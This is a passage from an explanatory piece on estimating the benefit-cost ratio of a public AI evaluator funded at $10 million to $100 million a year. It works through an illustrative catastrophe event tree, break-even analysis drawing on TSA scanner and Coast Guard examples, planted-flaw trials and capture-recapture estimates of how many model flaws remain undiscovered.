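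**Flaws fixed.** The evaluator reports 15 serious flaws in a year, six of which the developer's own testers had already found. Six of the other nine would have been found after release, when a repair costs $400,000 instead of $100,000, so fixing them early saves $1.8 million. The last three would never have been found, so the developer spends $300,000 on repairs it would not otherwise have made. The net saving is $1.5 million, not counting the harm the flaws would have done, which belongs in the next two layers.

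**Common harms avoided.** Criminals would have used some of the nine flaws to steal $16 million. With the flaws fixed, they still steal three-quarters of that by switching to other models, so the benefit is $4 million. An analyst would need good fraud records to estimate this.

**Catastrophe risk reduced.** This comes to $62.5 million, by a calculation set out below.

| Layer | Yearly benefit | Running total | Running total per dollar of budget |
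|---|---|---|---|
| Testing costs saved | $1.5m | $1.5m | 0.15 |
| Flaws fixed | $1.5m | $3m | 0.30 |
| Common harms avoided | $4m | $7m | 0.70 |
| Catastrophe risk reduced | $62.5m | $69.5m | 6.95 |

The evaluator returns 70 cents per dollar without the catastrophe layer and about $7 with it. Nine-tenths of the total comes from that layer, whose figures are the hardest to check. The first three layers, which are firmer, would cover the $10 million budget on their own if the criminals would have stolen $28 million instead of $16 million.

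### Counting each benefit once

The easiest mistake is to price each fixed flaw, for example at what a bug bounty would have paid for it, and then add the harm the flaw would have caused. This counts the same benefit twice, because fixing a flaw is valuable mainly for the harm it prevents. The flaw layer should include only the savings on repairs.

A less obvious mistake is to credit the evaluator with both the money a replacement would have cost and the harm the replacement would have prevented. Suppose that without the evaluator, a foreign government would have spent $3 million on its own tests, which would have prevented 60% as much harm. The evaluator saved that government $3 million but prevented only the other 40% of the harm, because the government's tests would have prevented the rest.

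Large cyberattacks could fall into either of the last two layers. To avoid counting them twice, the analyst can set a boundary, for example by treating losses below $1 billion as common harms and larger ones as catastrophes. Similarly, the analyst should not add deaths separately if the $1 trillion loss in the catastrophe layer already includes the value of lives. At the US figure, that loss would equal about 70,000 deaths.

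The analyst must also subtract the harm from testing, including accidents during tests, false reassurance and delay. If delaying a model costs $4 billion a year, as in the earlier example, holding up a release for six days would cost $66 million, more than the value of the whole catastrophe layer.

### The catastrophe layer

The calculation is an event tree that ends with the evaluator preventing a catastrophe.

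| Step | Invented value | Yearly probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe happens if the public evaluator does no work | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| It comes from a model that the evaluator would test | 50% | 0.25% |
| The evaluator finds the danger that the developer missed | 10% | 0.025% |
| The developer acts on the finding | 50% | 0.0125% |
| The action prevents the catastrophe | 50% | 0.00625% |

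The evaluator lowers the yearly probability by 0.00625 percentage points, or one in 16,000. If the loss would be $1 trillion, this reduction is worth $62.5 million a year.

The 50% for acting should be the chance that a developer acts on evidence of a catastrophic danger, which may be higher than the chance that it acts on a typical report. The 0.5% must be the risk that remains after the developer's own tests and safeguards. Using the risk without any testing would credit the evaluator with some of the developer's work. The one-release example had the same structure, except that the developer always acted on an alarm.

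None of the steps looks especially unlikely, but together they leave only one-eightieth of the original risk for the evaluator to remove. Someone who multiplied only the 0.5% by the $1 trillion would get an expected loss of $5 billion a year and might greatly overestimate the evaluator's benefit.

### What a larger budget would have to achieve

On a $10 million budget, the catastrophe layer alone gives a benefit-cost ratio of 6.25. If the budget were $100 million and the results stayed the same, the ratio would be about 0.6. A larger budget would presumably improve the results, most directly by raising the 10% chance of finding what the developer missed. The table shows how high that chance would have to be, with everything else unchanged and the other layers left out.

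| Yearly budget | Chance of finding the danger at which the whole programme pays | Chance at which the increase from $10m pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1.6% | – |
| $20m | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| $100m | 16% | 24.4% |

These are the three sums in the debate over the American centre. The House committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported authorising more than $20 million, according to Roll Call. On these figures, raising funding to $20 million requires only a slight improvement in the tests, while raising it to $100 million requires the centre to become almost two and a half times as good at finding what developers miss. That may be possible for a centre that currently lacks the staff for expert attacks and uplift studies, but Congress could ask it for evidence that its testing would improve that much.

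### How far the ratio could be wrong

Suppose the true value of each of the five probabilities could be as low as a third of its estimate or as high as three times it. If all five are a third of their estimates, the ratio on a $10 million budget falls from 6.25 to about 0.03. The highest possible ratio is 450, because three of the probabilities start at 50% and can only double, while the other two can triple.

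The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 12 either way, as in the earlier five-step example, and the ratio runs from 0.5 to 73. The limit of 100% would lower the top of that range somewhat. But the errors may not be independent. A developer that doesn't take outside testing seriously might restrict the evaluator's access, which makes flaws harder to find, and also ignore the flaws the evaluator reports.

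Changing one value at a time is more useful for a decision. With the $10 million budget, dividing any one value by three still leaves a ratio of about 2, and dividing two values by three brings it below 1. With the $100 million budget and no better results, multiplying a single value by three raises the ratio above 1. On these inputs, the case for the smaller budget is therefore fairly strong, while the case for the larger one is uncertain.

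Using averages instead of middle guesses would raise the estimate. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.17%, 0.5% or 1.5%, using the average raises the catastrophe layer to about $90 million.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis runs the calculation backwards. The analyst works out the smallest reduction in risk at which the programme pays for itself, then asks whether the programme is likely to achieve it:

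smallest worthwhile reduction = (cost − other benefits) / loss.

If the loss would be $1 trillion, a $10 million programme with no other benefits has to cut the yearly probability by 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000) to break even. That is one five-hundredth of the 0.5% risk in the example. Counting the $7 million in benefits from the firmer layers lowers the required cut to three in a million.

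| Loss from a catastrophe | Reduction needed for $10m a year | Reduction needed for $100m a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

US homeland security agencies use this method when they cannot estimate the benefits of a rule. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, describes its use for airport body scanners. The Transportation Security Administration calculated that, to break even, the scanners had to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The programme cost about $2.1 billion over ten years, which implies a loss of roughly $1 billion to $5 billion per attack. These losses include only the direct costs of an attack. If they also included the wider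 damage to the economy, the scanners would need to prevent fewer attacks to break even.

A break-even figure is useful only if there is something to compare it with. RAND, a research organisation, proposed combining break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk, and applied the idea to a rule on travel documents at US land borders. Past incidents can also serve as a comparison. GAO's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* puts the cost of a Coast Guard rule on cyber security at about $139 million a year, and notes that the Coast Guard could not put a value on the benefits. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes a 2017 attack that cost a shipping company nearly $300 million. The rule would break even if it prevented one such attack about every two years.

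The Coast Guard also cites a count of 46 successful attacks worldwide that significantly affected shipping from 2010 to 2020, about four a year. If every attack cost $300 million, the rule would have to prevent one in nine of them to break even, although it covers only American ships and facilities. Most attacks probably cost less, but the count is probably incomplete too. Even a comparison this rough isn't possible for AI catastrophes.

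### Mueller and Stewart's criticism

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, who use break-even analysis, criticise the Department of Homeland Security for spending heavily without properly analysing risk. Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes their complaint that officials focus on worst cases, add probabilities they should multiply, and assess relative instead of absolute risk.

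*Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013) responded to an early version of the scanner rule, which said only that scanners generally reduce the chance of a successful attack. Harper and colleagues pointed out that one more bomb-sniffing dog would do that too, and that the agency had to show the reduction was worth the cost.

They put the cost of the scanners at $1.2 billion a year and the loss from a downed airliner at $25 billion. They estimated that metal detectors, passenger resistance and the difficulty of building a working bomb already gave an attack a 75% chance of failing, and that scanners would raise that to 97%. On these figures, scanners were worthwhile only if an attack would otherwise succeed about once every five years. They thought that very unlikely, since nobody had boarded an aircraft in the United States with explosives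 on their body in the nine years before the scanners arrived.

Their figure seems to count attempted attacks, not just successful ones. The scanners raise the chance that an attempt fails by 22 percentage points, which saves about $5.5 billion per attempt, so they pay for themselves if there is one attempt every five years. But they stop 85% to 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which saves about $22 billion per otherwise successful attack. Counted that way, they pay for themselves if there is one such attack every 18 years. The break-even rate therefore changes about fourfold depending on what "attack" means. An unclear baseline would cause the same kind of problem in the catastrophe layer.

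Nine years without an attack that scanners could have stopped is also weaker evidence of a low attack rate than it seems. If such attacks came once every 5.25 years on average, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing none in nine years.

Mueller and Stewart's case against the total spending is stronger. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they examined the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic security budget by 2009. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half of the risk, and that the new money removed another 45%. Even so, the spending would be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, or more than four a day.

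That conclusion depends on the size of the attack they chose. Their figures imply a loss of $100 million per attack. If an attack cost $1 trillion instead, the same spending would be worthwhile at a yearly probability of 17%. Mueller and Stewart accept that preventing a nuclear attack on a crowded city could justify large sums, but argue that the money should then go towards tracking nuclear material, which addresses that threat directly.

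For AI evaluation, when the loss is $1 trillion or more, almost any budget breaks even at a probability so small that nobody can confidently call it implausible. "One in 100,000" sounds easy to achieve, but it would sound just as easy for any other programme that might prevent a catastrophe. It is better to express the threshold as something evaluators could measure, such as the 1.6% chance of finding what the developer missed. A programme that breaks even may still be a poor choice if the same money would reduce the risk more elsewhere. For biological attacks, the obvious comparison is with screening orders for synthetic DNA.

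Harper and colleagues also suggest analysing a programme whose details are secret by assuming that it works as intended and checking whether it would then be worth the cost. If it wouldn't be, the analyst doesn't need the secret details. In the catastrophe layer, assuming that the developer always acts on a finding and that the action always works raises the benefit to $250 million, or 2.5 times the larger budget of $100 million. Since that budget passes the test, the decision depends on how often developers really act and how well their fixes work.

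### Records that would narrow the range

An evaluator can collect evidence on several of these values as it works. Link and Scott recommend that NIST train its project managers to collect data on a programme's effects from the start, rather than wait for a survey years later. They add that more responses would let analysts calculate confidence intervals. The encryption study had to ask people in 2018 to imagine the previous two decades without the standard, but an AI evaluator could ask a developer about its plans a week before giving it the test results.

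| Record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| The developer's plans before it sees a result, and what it does afterwards | How often developers act on findings |
| Forecasts of each result | How much the result told people that they did not already expect |
| The share of deliberately planted flaws that the evaluator finds | The chance of finding what the developer missed |
| Flaws still open where testing started later | What the developer would have fixed anyway |
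| Flaws that independent testers both find | The evaluator's additional findings, and how many flaws remain |

Suppose these records and repeat tests of the developer's fixes made it possible to estimate the chances that the evaluator finds a danger, that the developer acts and that the action works, each to within a factor of 1.5. If the other two of the five values could still be wrong by a factor of three, the range for the ratio would shrink from 0.5–73 to about 1.1–34. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from those two values, the yearly risk of a catastrophe and the share of that risk that comes from tested models, which these records do little to narrow.

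**Decisions and forecasts.** Before the evaluator reports a result, the developer could deposit its planned release date and safeguards with a third party. If the plan changed after 12 of 40 reports, the developer acted 30% of the time, and using that figure instead of 50% would cut the catastrophe layer to $37.5 million. The developer's staff could also forecast each result, which would show how much they learned from it, as the plan can't. If they had put a 90% chance on the evaluator beating a safeguard, the evaluator's success told them little, and they may have been about to strengthen the safeguard anyway.

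Developers could misstate their plans in the log. One that wanted to seem responsible could record a stricter plan than its real one, which would make the evaluator look useless. One that wanted to please the government could record a laxer plan, which would make the evaluator look more useful than it was. Documents that the developer writes for its own use, such as a draft safety report or a launch schedule, would be harder to manipulate.

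**Planted flaws.** A developer could weaken the safeguards on a copy of a model that it never releases, and let the evaluator test it without saying where the weaknesses are. To match the step in the catastrophe layer, the flaws should be ones that the developer's own testers have tried and failed to find. If the evaluator finds two out of 20, its success rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. Finding ten out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 18%, which corresponds to a ratio between roughly 3 and 11 on the $10 million budget.

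Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the people who plant them think like the people who look for them. Evaluators who know a test contains planted flaws may also search harder than usual, so the developer should mix such tests in with ordinary ones.

Testing safeguards in a random order, as suggested earlier for fraud, would also show how many flaws developers fix unprompted. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 safeguards in January and another 12 in April, and finds 12 serious flaws in the first group but only nine in the second. Developers then seem to have fixed about a quarter of their flaws within three months without its help, while the rest would have stayed open. The estimate for the American centre's report on ChatGPT Agent had to rely on a guess for the probability that a flaw would have stayed open.

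The difference between 12 and nine could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 220 flaws in the January group (by the formula for comparing two groups), so evaluators would have to combine results over several years. Developers might also apply what they learn in January to the safeguards due for testing in April, which would make the evaluator look less useful than it was. An evaluator should not delay testing the safeguard it is most worried about, so the lottery suits only safeguards of similar importance.

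### What the overlap between testers reveals

The last record in the table uses a method that biologists developed to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably small. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) applies this method to two people who search the same software for defects.

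In the layered example, the evaluator found 15 flaws, six of which the developer's testers had also found. Suppose the developer's testers found 20 in total. The overlap then gives an estimate of the total, as in the earlier example of two lists:

total flaws = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50.

The two teams found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The evaluator found nine of the estimated 30 flaws that the developer missed, or 30%. This is consistent with the 10% in the catastrophe layer, because a danger that could cause a catastrophe may be much harder to find than a typical flaw.

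The formula assumes that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Teams that use similar methods break this assumption. If both try the same published attacks, they find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap makes the formula underestimate how many flaws neither team found. El-Emam and Laitenberger measure this dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the teams are independent. If the odds that the evaluator finds a flaw are twice as high for flaws the developer found as for those it missed, the estimated number that neither found doubles to 42, and the evaluator found only 18% of what the developer missed.

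The same thing happens if some flaws are easier to find. Suppose a model has 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones, and each team independently finds half the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each finds about 23 flaws, with about ten in common. The formula gives a total of about 52, but the true number is 100. Nearly all the flaws it misses are hard ones, which may include the most dangerous.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on biology, few flaws will appear in both teams' reports, even if together they have found most of the flaws. The overlap also shrinks if the developer fixes the flaws the first team found before the second team starts. Both teams should therefore test the same version for the same kinds of harm, and agree beforehand on when two reports describe the same flaw.

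Small counts make the estimate more uncertain. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of the method in simulations and preferred one by Chapman, which corrects for small samples. If the two teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with six in common, Chapman's version gives a total of 47 instead of 50. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range as well as a single figure. In this example, a standard approximation that assumes the teams are independent gives a 95% interval of about 35 to 80 flaws, including about six to 51 that neither team found.

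Researchers disagree about whether two testers are enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive because they also judged the method by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting the software again. Both can be right because an inaccurate estimate of the remaining flaws may still show that there are too many to stop looking. With two teams, a developer could use the overlap in their findings to decide whether to pay for another round of testing, but an analyst should not put the estimate directly into a benefit-cost ratio.

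Comparing four or more teams is feasible. If the British institute and the four private organisations that examined GPT-5.6 tested the same version for the same kinds of flaw, OpenAI already has the lists it would need.
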